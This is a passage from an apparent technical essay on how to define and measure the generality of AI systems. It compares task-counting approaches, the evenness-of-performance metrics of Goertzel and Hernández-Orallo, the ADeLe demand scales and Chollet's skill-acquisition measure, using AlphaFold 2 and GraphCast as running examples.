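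Whether this is one task or 1,380 depends on the purpose. The developers trained one network to minimise one weighted error, so for them it was one task. A meteorologist deciding which forecasts to trust needs to consider the 1,380 targets separately. But 1,380 is a poor measure of generality, because the targets are closely related. A model that predicts the temperature well at 36 hours will almost certainly predict it well at 48.

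### AlphaFold 2 by protein, family and use

AlphaFold 2 usually counts as having one task. The Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits it with superhuman performance on the task of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, lists it under narrow AI, which it defines as AI trained for "a specific task or family of tasks". Under that definition, a system can be narrow even if it performs many tasks, as long as they belong to the same family.

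If each protein is a task, the public database of AlphaFold predictions covers more than 260 million tasks. Nobody knows how many of these tasks AlphaFold 2 passes, because most of the proteins have no experimental structure to compare the predictions with.

Biologists also group proteins that share a common ancestor into families, and the standard catalogues list more than 20,000. Counting by family would probably lower AlphaFold 2's pass rate. A small family would count as much as one with a million members, and AlphaFold 2 tends to do worse on small families because they give it few related sequences to work with. The number of families also depends on how similar two proteins must be to belong together.

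Counting tasks by use gives a different list. A chemist may use a structure predicted by AlphaFold 2 to look for where a drug could bind, and a geneticist may use the same structure to judge whether a mutation is harmful. AlphaFold 2 outputs the same coordinates for both, and they do the rest of the work. Likewise, Lam and colleagues used GraphCast's forecasts to predict the paths of tropical cyclones, but a separate tracking program had to find the cyclones in the output. Counting every use may be a reasonable way to measure usefulness, but a network would then become more general whenever somebody thought of a new use for it, even though the network itself had not changed.

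### A list based on human abilities

Since any list involves a choice, one remedy is to fix the list in advance. The best-known attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, from the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that theory from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests.

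| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

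These are still the only scores on the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition, so a current model such as Claude Fable 5.2 has no official score. Anyone can produce an unofficial score, because the definition describes tasks in words and leaves the grading to human judgment. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders may disagree.

The main advantage of a fixed list is that nobody can shorten it to suit a particular system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this but notes that the choice of tests and weights was discretionary, even though the psychological theory is older than the dispute about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. Some of theirs are hard to defend, since moving a mouse pointer quickly counts for 1% of the total and all of natural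 science counts for 2%.

The theory doesn't determine the number of domains either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores generality with five domains from the same theory: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and a sensory and motor domain that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten domains to two, reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge, to keep its equations manageable. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents its own cognitive framework. The choice of domains affects the score a good deal. If we keep only mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, and reading and writing, which roughly match the first four LAPITHS domains, GPT-5 gets 31 points out of 40, or 78% instead of 57%.

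AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and Aurora would all score 0% on the test. Their inputs and outputs don't fit any of the ten domains, and Hendrycks and colleagues intentionally leave out specialised professional skills. The test therefore classes all three as narrow, but gives them the same score as a program that does nothing.

### Paid work and the five levels

A list of paid work would include the specialists' skills, since some people are paid to forecast the weather or determine protein structures. One current test of this kind is GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, another language model compares two answers to the same prompt, and the results are used to calculate a rating like a chess player's. The rating shows which model tends to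 do better but not how many kinds of work a model does well enough, so it measures capability more than breadth.

Suppose someone set a passing score and weighted each kind of work by the hours people spend on it. If forecasters account for one working hour in 10,000, GraphCast's breadth is at most 0.01%. That seems a fair description of its place in the economy, but the weights would change as AI spread. If forecasters lost their jobs to GraphCast, its breadth would fall to zero, even though its forecasts were as good as before. Work that nobody could do by hand, such as determining 260 million protein structures, would never have had much weight.

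Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid exact counts by using five levels, with a level 0 for systems that can't do anything:

- G.1: one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains.
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective.
- G.3: several domains that involve different cognitive abilities, such as language and logic.
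- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks.

They put the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. An advantage of such coarse levels is that splitting a task rarely moves a system by more than one level, though it can still make a difference at the bottom of the scale. Waymo is at G.2 because driving involves several tasks, including planning routes and avoiding obstacles. By that standard, AlphaFold 2 could also be at G.2, since it handles single protein chains from thousands of families, but it belongs at G.1 if structure prediction is one task. GraphCast has the same ambiguity. Aurora, counted with all its fine-tuned versions, fits G.2 more clearly, because air quality, waves and weather are different but related problems. None of these three systems reaches G.3. The two highest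 levels again depend on a list of what humans do.

### Counting tasks by their solutions

Another approach is to look at what solves a task, and to count two tasks as distinct only if no single policy solves both. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, supplies the formal part. For a task μ with results between 0 and 1 and a tolerance ε, the acceptable policies are

A(μ) = { π : R(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε }

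where R(π, μ) is the expected result of policy π. Two tasks are then distinct if their sets of acceptable policies don't overlap.

The number of tasks depends on the tolerance for error. One of Hernández-Orallo's examples, a test also used with animals, asks which of two panels has fewer dots. The dots vary in size so that choosing the lighter panel doesn't always work. But a program that samples 100 random points in each panel and picks the lighter one, without counting dots, is still right about 87% of the time. If 80% is good enough, this program solves both "find the panel with fewer dots" and "find the lighter panel", and the two count as one task. If the tester requires 99% on both, they are almost certainly distinct, because the correct answers differ too often.

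A more serious problem is that, by this criterion, nearly all tasks with clear instructions are the same task. The dot tasks can conflict because they have identical inputs and no instructions. But a program that sends amino-acid sequences to AlphaFold 2 and weather maps to GraphCast is a single policy that is acceptable for both tasks, so protein structure prediction and weather forecasting count as one task.

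To avoid this, the criterion has to depend on the size of the policy. Hernández-Orallo measures a policy's demands by its length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of computing steps it takes. With a measure like this, two tasks could count as distinct if the best joint solution is nearly as long as the two separate solutions combined. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast have little in common, so their domains would probably count as two tasks, while most of GraphCast's 1,380 targets would together count as one.

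### The distance between tasks

Achille and colleagues develop this idea into a distance. As *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) explains it, the distance from one task to another is the amount of additional structure one has to learn to solve the second, given a solution to the first. Formally,

d(D₁ → D₂) = max over p₁ of min over p₂ of K(p₂ | p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ range over the simplest models that fit each dataset as well as possible for their complexity, and K(p₂ | p₁) is the length of the shortest program that turns p₁ into p₂. The distance is not symmetric. Someone who can solve a complex task may need to learn almost nothing to solve a simple one, but not the other way round.

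Achille and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the distance from a merged task to either of its parts is at most a small constant. They also prove that the distance from D₁ to D₂ is the same, up to a constant, as the distance from D₁ to the two combined. So it hardly matters whether we describe GraphCast's work as one task or 1,380, because the measure depends on how much there is to learn, and relabelling the forecasts doesn't add to that.

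The drawback is that the distance no longer gives a count. To get one, a tester must decide how far apart two tasks have to be to count separately. With a short cut-off distance, forecasts for the stratosphere and for the surface might count as two tasks, and with a long one, all of Aurora's fields might count as one. Adding up the total amount of structure would avoid the cut-off, but it wouldn't measure how many tasks a system can do. AlphaFold 2 contains a great deal of information about proteins and could easily outscore a program that plays ten simple board games.

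The exact distance also cannot be computed in general, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Achille and colleagues propose a version for neural networks that replaces program length with the amount of information that training puts into the weights. This version can be computed for large networks, but it depends on the type of network and lacks several properties of a true distance. Their definitions also assume a fixed set of possible labels, like "cat" and "dog", whereas protein and weather models output continuous numbers. Nobody seems to have calculated these distances for AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast.

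### Generality as multitask learning

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to avoid both a fixed list and any assumption about underlying intelligence. They argue that tests of intelligence predict poorly how useful language models are, and that testers should measure generality directly, as a multitask learning problem. They define it as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q:

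E(M) = average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. This is the weighted average score again, written for a possibly infinite set of tasks. In their illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three sports, one only for handball and badminton, and one for a supposed general athletic ability. The first does best. But the comparison works because someone has already decided that Q consists of these three sports. With only handball and badminton in Q, the second engineer would have done nothing wrong.

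Dhar and colleagues leave Q open and ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but "representative" has no meaning until someone says what the sample should represent. AlphaFold 2's score is roughly its accuracy multiplied by the weight of structure prediction in Q, so the definition gives no result until the tester specifies Q. Dhar and colleagues later argue that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail on different kinds of task. They add a measure of how performance spreads over levels of difficulty, which captures evenness and not the number of tasks.

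Their theoretical argument for multitask testing contains a mistake about how the number of tasks affects uncertainty. They claim that testing on n tasks with m examples each reduces the uncertainty about a model's average performance to around 1/√(nm). But their derivation gives two sources of error, about 1/√m from the limited number of examples per task and about 1/√n from the limited number of tasks. The final formula omits the second. With 100 tasks and 10,000 examples each, ignoring constants, the formula gives an error of 0.001, but the limited number of tasks alone contributes an error of 0.1.

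More examples can't remove that error, so a tester needs many tasks. Splitting one task into several would raise the count, but the derivation also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from Q. Counting GraphCast's forecasts as 1,380 tasks instead of one would make the estimate seem about 37 times as precise (√1,380 ≈ 37) with no new measurements.

### Counting without costs

Even a perfect count of tasks would be incomplete because, as Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, definitions based on breadth count what a system produces but not the resources needed to produce it. A large enough collection of narrow programs can satisfy such a definition. For example, adding GraphCast to AlphaFold 2 raises the count from one to two, but only because a separate team had already trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 specialised chips.

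Kriuk therefore calls a system narrow if people have to change it from outside whenever its circumstances change. AlphaFold 2 is narrow by this definition, but so are most large language models, because people adapt them by writing prompts and fine-tuning. Kriuk accepts this consequence and treats narrowness as a matter of degree, measured partly by the number of settings that people must choose. Counting settings has the same weakness as counting tasks, because the total depends on how they are divided. A learning rate schedule can count as one setting or several, and two numbers can be encoded as one.

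The objection is a good reason to report the resources a system uses, but it doesn't require abandoning breadth as a measure. As in Majumdar's definition of AGI, a tester could set a limit on data, computing or human effort and count only the tasks a system passes within it. A frozen AlphaFold 2 would pass one domain using few resources, and raising the limit would not increase its count unless the tester also allowed retraining.

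### Whether "narrow" depends on a human list

Treating protein structure prediction as one task is partly a human habit. Few people predict protein structures, so one phrase is enough for all of that work, while translation, arithmetic and chess each have their own name. A list of tasks written by structural biologists might have a hundred entries for proteins and one for "language". Barack and Jaegle go further, arguing that intelligence always belongs to an agent in a particular context, so no single scale can compare agents adapted to different niches.

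The usual definitions rely on human abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects to such definitions in general, and also notes that Demis Hassabis's description of AGI, a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can, leaves out physical tasks such as walking. The same criticism applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and to the top two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels.

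Some systems can be compared without a list of tasks, however. If one system scores at least as high as another on every possible input, it passes every task the other passes, however anyone groups or weights the inputs. The program that combines AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast is therefore at least as broad as either of them. Claude Fable 5.2 is also at least as broad as AlphaFold 2 if it can call AlphaFold 2 as a tool and uses it for every protein. Without the tool, this argument doesn't apply to Fable 5.2, because specialist models are still better on unfamiliar proteins.

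Calling AlphaFold 2 "narrow" requires only the weak assumption that a fair task list doesn't put nearly all its weight on proteins. Lists of human abilities and of paid work satisfy it. So does universal intelligence, a measure that uses no human list, on any ordinary reference machine. A human list has much more influence on finer judgments, such as whether AlphaFold 2 is narrower than GraphCast. That answer can change if someone splits proteins into families but counts weather as one task.

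## Separating generality from capability by how evenly performance is spread

The number of tasks a system passes rises when it becomes more skilled as well as when it becomes broader. Some measures avoid mixing the two by scoring only how the system's success is distributed.

### Goertzel's intellectual breadth

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early proposal of this kind in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). His "degree of generality" was meant to draw a rigorous line between general and narrow AI. He restates it as intellectual breadth in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021).

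The measure extends Legg and Hutter's framework. A context c is an environment together with a goal and a period of time. In each context the agent has a value x, which is its expected reward per unit of computing resources, and each context has a weight w, which the tester chooses. The share of the agent's total success that comes from context c is then

p(c) = w(c) · x(c) / Σ w · x, with the sum over all contexts

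and the agent's breadth is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Entropy is 0 when all the success comes from one context and highest when every context contributes equally. If the five tasks have equal weights and costs, the chess engine has a breadth of 0 bits. The all-rounder that scores 30 on each task and the program that scores 60 on each both have a breadth of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, because dividing by the total removes the difference between their scores. Goertzel therefore calls breadth "largely orthogonal" to capability.

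With one context per field, the measure gives sensible results for the specialists. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast each get 0 bits, and Aurora gets 2 bits if its fine-tuned versions do equally well in four fields. But if each of the 260 million proteins in the AlphaFold database is a context, and AlphaFold 2 does equally well on all of them, its breadth is almost 28 bits. A system that handles a thousand other tasks and no proteins gets only 10 bits. Giving proteins less weight doesn't correct this. AlphaFold 2 would still get almost 28 bits if all the proteins together carried a millionth of the total weight, because the formula compares each context only with the agent's other successes.

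Dividing by resources causes a different problem. If a system earns the same reward on two tasks but one takes a thousand times as much computing, the less demanding task supplies 99.9% of the total, and the system's breadth is about 0.01 bits instead of 1.

### Success up to a level of difficulty

Getting some questions right in every task can also make an agent seem more general than it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that each answer 62.5% of the questions in six tasks correctly. The first gets something right in every task, but it makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong. The second fails two tasks completely, but it answers the easy questions reliably and fails only as they get harder. Hernández-Orallo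 and colleagues consider the second agent more general because, in their view, a fully general agent can do everything up to some level of difficulty.

To apply this idea, a tester gives every task a difficulty h and plots ψ(h), the agent's average success at that difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four quantities follow from the curve:

- Capability is the area under it: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- The moment gives more weight to success on harder tasks: M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh.
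- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1/S.

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, M equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is 0 and the generality is infinite. Moving some of the agent's success from easy tasks to harder ones leaves the area unchanged but increases M, so the spread grows. In the idealised case where success falls with difficulty along a normal curve, the spread is that curve's standard deviation.

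High generality in this sense makes a system predictable. If the spread is 0, anyone who knows the system's capability and a task's difficulty knows whether the system will succeed. If two systems both have a spread of 0, the more capable one solves everything the other solves.

### Two systems with the same capability

Suppose a test covers protein structure and language, with five levels of difficulty and the same number of tasks from each domain at every level. Each level is one unit wide, so level 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1. System A solves levels 1 to 3 in both domains. System B solves all five levels in protein structure but only level 1 in language.

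| | Success at levels 1 to 5 | Ψ | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both domains | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 4.5 | √(9 − 9) = 0 |
| B, both domains | 1, ½, ½, ½, ½ | 3 | 6.5 | √(13 − 9) = 2 |
| B, proteins only | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 |

The two systems are equally capable on the full test, but A's generality is infinite and B's is ½. On protein tasks alone, B's spread is also 0, so B counts as fully general even though it is a specialist. Like a count of tasks, the metric depends on which tasks the tester includes.

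A specialist can still appear general even after more domains are added to the test. Suppose a system solves protein tasks at all five levels and nothing else, and proteins make up 1% of the tasks at each level. Its spread is 5 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.5. A generalist whose success falls steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 6 has a spread of about 1.7. The specialist therefore appears more than three times as general, because it solves so few tasks that it has little success to spread out.

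Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version, which runs from −1 to 1 and partly corrects this. It compares an agent with one of equal capability that succeeds equally often at every difficulty. If q is the highest difficulty in the test, then for an agent that does better on easier tasks,

γ = √(1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ)))

An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty scores 1, one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty scores 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks scores −1. On a test that goes up to difficulty 10, the generalist scores 0.93 and the pure specialist 0.71. This ranks them correctly, but 0.71 is very high for a system that fails at least 99% of the tasks at every level.

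Gaining a skill can also make a system less general by this metric. If system A gets access to AlphaFold 2 and can now solve levels 4 and 5 in protein structure too, its capability rises to 4, but its spread rises from 0 to 1, even though it can still do everything it could before. Likewise, if the program that scores 60 on five tasks improves to 100 at chess, its intellectual breadth falls from 2.32 to 2.29 bits. This is acceptable if the measures are used to predict failures from difficulty, since the improved system is less predictable, but it makes them a poor guide to how much a system can do.

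### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to existing and new test results from many kinds of subject. The table shows the average normalised generality in each group and its correlation with capability. Where the table gives two values, the researchers set the difficulty in two ways.

| Test | Subjects | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
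|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Completing letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, 6 types of neural network | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 classifiers | 0.75 / 0.84 | −0.32 / 0.11 |
| 45 Atari games | 23 AI systems, with a human reference | 0.88 / 0.83 | −0.01 / −0.17 |
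| 49 other video games | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate cognition | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Most of the correlations between generality and capability are weak, which supports treating them as separate quantities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for a tendency of more capable subjects to be less general, and found a notable one only for iris flowers under one measure of difficulty. They distrust the high correlation for distorted images because that test covered only a small range of difficulties.

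The letter series come closest to a test of specialists. Two of the programs, which look for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet, were among the most capable subjects but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were designed for and failed easy series of other kinds. A specialist should score this way on a measure of generality when the test is mixed.

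The metric does less well on the earlier comparison between people and Q-learning, where it rated Q-learning as more general even though the two had similar capability. The rats' low score is also hard to interpret. Their success depended little on how many odours they had to remember, which may mean the number of odours is a poor measure of difficulty for a rat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues read a group's average generality as a sign of how well the difficulty scale explains the group's behaviour, so a low score can reflect a fault in the scale rather than narrowness in the subject.

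### How to set difficulty

The iris results depended on the difficulty scale. One scale rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. The other used the number of questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Changing the scale reversed the sign of the correlation between generality and capability and changed which classifier was the most general.

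GraphCast's generality would also depend on how difficulty is defined. Suppose it solves a target when its error is lower than that of the conventional forecast HRES. If lead time sets the difficulty, GraphCast fails some targets at every level, because its error at the top of the atmosphere is nearly always higher than that of HRES, for short forecasts as well as long ones. Its success rate probably stays near 90% at all lead times, which gives a normalised generality close to 0. If altitude sets the difficulty, most of its failures are on the hardest targets and its generality is close to 1.

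Both scales stay within one field. A test that covers weather and language needs a way to place tasks as different as a five-day forecast and the translation of a poem on the same scale. Suppose a tester of systems A and B decides that language is harder than it seemed and moves its levels 2 to 5 up to levels 6 to 9. The order of tasks within each domain stays the same, and so do both systems' answers. B now solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, so its spread is 0. A solves levels 1 to 3, fails 4 and 5, solves 6 and 7, and fails the rest, for a spread of about 2.8. Both have a capability of 5, but B, the specialist, now counts as more general than A.

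One possible way to compare the difficulty of different tasks is by how often some population fails at them. Few people could predict a protein's structure without a computer, so if the population were human, nearly every protein task would be at the top of the difficulty scale. AlphaFold 2 would then solve only very hard tasks and have close to the lowest possible generality. If the population consisted of structure-prediction programs, many of the same tasks would be rated easy.

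Difficulty can also be measured by the resources a solution needs. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In principle this applies to any task, but it is hard to estimate for weather, because a program based on the equations of physics might be far shorter than GraphCast but take longer to run. The measure would also barely distinguish long forecasts from short ones. A ten-day forecast takes GraphCast ten times as long as a one-day forecast, which adds only about 3.3 bits, although forecasters consider the longer forecast much harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible but leave it to future research.

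### The ADeLe demand scales

A more recent approach describes each level of difficulty in writing and rates every question against those descriptions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which an EU framework for classifying AI models also uses. ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate figure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

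For example, in one classic puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks this way. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the levels those people agreed on.

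Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more on any other scale. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the questions on that curve correctly. If a tester repeated the hardest of these questions 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3. Unlike the results of factor analysis, a model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models take the test.

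Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities, which shows how even its abilities are without reducing them to a single generality score. Larger models mostly had more knowledge. Models that reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions in the battery test understanding other minds.

To check whether the ratings capture real difficulty, Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which questions each model would get right. They compared these predictions with ones from a numerical summary of the question's words and from a language model fine-tuned on the full text. The table shows how often each method gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

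| Basis of the prediction | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings' advantage grows as the questions become less familiar, which is good evidence that the ratings describe something common to many text tasks. They are less informative about the strongest models. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues say the battery has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 probably need harder questions.

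ADeLe provides a way to compare difficulty across subjects, at least for text, which the 2021 metric lacks. A tester could take the highest demand in each question as its difficulty and calculate the spread of a model's performance across law, chemistry and logic. This still assumes that level 4 is equally hard in every subject, which depends on how well the level descriptions match.

Nobody appears to have applied the scales to a specialist system that doesn't work with language. Zhou and colleagues tested only language models and encourage others to extend the method to different kinds of system. The follow-up work is also limited to text. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which extends the approach from abilities to behavioural tendencies, describes the same 16,108 text questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, about the version that Nature published in April 2026, presents the method as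 a test of language models. The *ADELE technical blog* goes further, suggesting that a moderate set of basic capabilities may be common to humans, animals and machines.

AlphaFold 2 would be a difficult case for that idea. It can't read any of the questions, so it would score 0 on all 18 abilities. A request for a protein's structure would presumably rate high on natural science and spatial reasoning, so comparing those demands with AlphaFold 2's abilities would predict that it fails at protein structure prediction.

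## Skill-acquisition efficiency and Chollet's measure of intelligence

All the measures so far score what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that this is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a system can beat every human at something and still have no intelligence, and AlphaFold 2 may be an example.

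### Buying skill with knowledge or data

We can infer that a person who plays chess very well is intelligent, because they must have learned the game with abilities that they could also have used to learn other things. The inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers supplied its knowledge of chess. Chollet compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof, since in both cases people did the thinking.

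Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. Chollet's example is a table that stores game situations with a good response to each. When it meets a new situation, it gives the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would never improve at handling situations unlike those it had stored. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

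### Grades of generalisation

Chollet grades systems by how different a new situation can be from earlier ones before they fail:

- **No generalisation:** nothing can be new to the system. An example is a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game.
- **Local generalisation:** the system handles new cases of a known task after training on many similar ones, like a classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs.
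- **Broad generalisation:** the system handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would qualify.
- **Extreme generalisation:** the system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

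He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the tasks that fit within human experience.

A situation can be new to a system but not to its developers, who may have foreseen it and built in a response. Chollet calls generalisation "developer-aware" if the situation is new to both. The CASP competition partly meets this standard, since neither AlphaFold 2 nor its team at DeepMind had seen the answers. But the team had known for years what the task would be and had built the system for it. AlphaFold 2's result is therefore strong evidence of local generalisation but no evidence of broad generalisation. The same is true of GraphCast, which its developers tested on weather from after its training period.

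### The formula

In Chollet's formal version, an "intelligent system" trains on a task and then outputs a "skill program", which the system can no longer update. The tester runs only the skill program on new situations. For a neural network, the intelligent system is the training algorithm together with the untrained network, and the skill program is the trained network.

Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill θ on the task, and let IS₀ be the intelligent system before training. K(x | y) is again the length of the shortest program that turns y into x. Chollet defines three quantities, each relative to the length of Sol.

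**Generalisation difficulty** is

GD = K(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / K(Sol)

where TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. GD is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who already has TrainSol and the untrained system. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share that these explain, but the formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and his argument needs the formula.)

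**Priors** are the share of the solution already present in the untrained system:

P = (K(Sol) − K(Sol | IS₀)) / K(Sol)

Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts, however much of it the system contains.

**Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives at each training step t, added up over all steps:

E = Σ [K(Sol | ISₜ) − K(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / K(Sol)

If a system doesn't learn information the first time, that information counts as experience again when it reappears. A slow learner therefore accumulates more experience than a fast one from the same data.

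The intelligence of the system over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope, is then

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where the sum runs over every curriculum C (a sequence of training situations, responses and feedback) that brings the system to skill θ, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets about half the credit. The weight ω expresses how much the tester values skill at the task.

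Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, two untrained systems each contain 300 of those bits, and GD is 0.4. The fast learner picks up the other 700 bits the first time it encounters them, so P + E is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 and the ratio is 0.4. The slow learner receives 1,700 bits of relevant information before it reaches the same skill, so P + E is 0.3 + 1.7 = 2 and the ratio is 0.2. The fast learner therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

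The definitions also limit the ratio, up to small constants. Everything a learner knows after training was either there at the start or came from the data, so if it knows enough to write down Sol, P + E is at least 1. GD can't exceed 1 − P, because it already takes the untrained system into account. So if developers build in 90% of the solution, the ratio is at most 0.1, however well the system learns the rest.

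GD is in the numerator because Chollet thinks a task requires intelligence only if the simplest rule that fits past data is not enough to handle future data. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if the number is above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Lattimore and Hutter's learner, which always picks the simplest function that fits, could do well only on tasks with a GD of zero, and those tasks would add nothing to its score under this formula.

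### AlphaFold 2 as a product and as a learner

The frozen AlphaFold 2 is a skill program, so Chollet's definition gives it no score. A tester could still score it by treating it as an intelligent system that ignores all training and always outputs AlphaFold 2 as its skill program. For protein structure prediction, this system would contain the solution from the start, so priors (P) would be close to 1, experience (E) and generalization difficulty (GD) would be close to 0, and the score would be about 0. Its score for chess would be exactly 0, because no amount of training would bring it to the required skill.

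A superhuman specialist can be narrow because its skill covers few tasks, and unintelligent by Chollet's measure because it no longer acquires new skills. Making its predictions more accurate would change neither. Chollet still considers measuring skill entirely appropriate when the task itself is the goal. For example, a biologist who needs a protein structure has no reason to care how efficiently AlphaFold 2 learned.

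A large language model with frozen weights can score above zero on Chollet's measure, because it can still learn from the record of its earlier attempts. The model and that record together can count as an intelligent system, with everything the model learned in pretraining as a prior.

The training pipeline that produced AlphaFold 2 does learn, so it can have a score, but its developers built a good deal of knowledge into it. Jumper and colleagues designed the network around protein geometry. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and rotate, and it updates its representation of pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between any three points must be consistent with one another. This built-in knowledge is part of P, while the experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank count towards E.

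The alignments of related sequences are harder to classify. If the sequence databases are part of the system, their relevant content is a prior, but an alignment supplied as part of each question doesn't count against the system. The predicted structures that the team added to the training data are also hard to classify, because they derive from the same experiments. They count as experience only to the extent that they gave the final network information it hadn't already learned.

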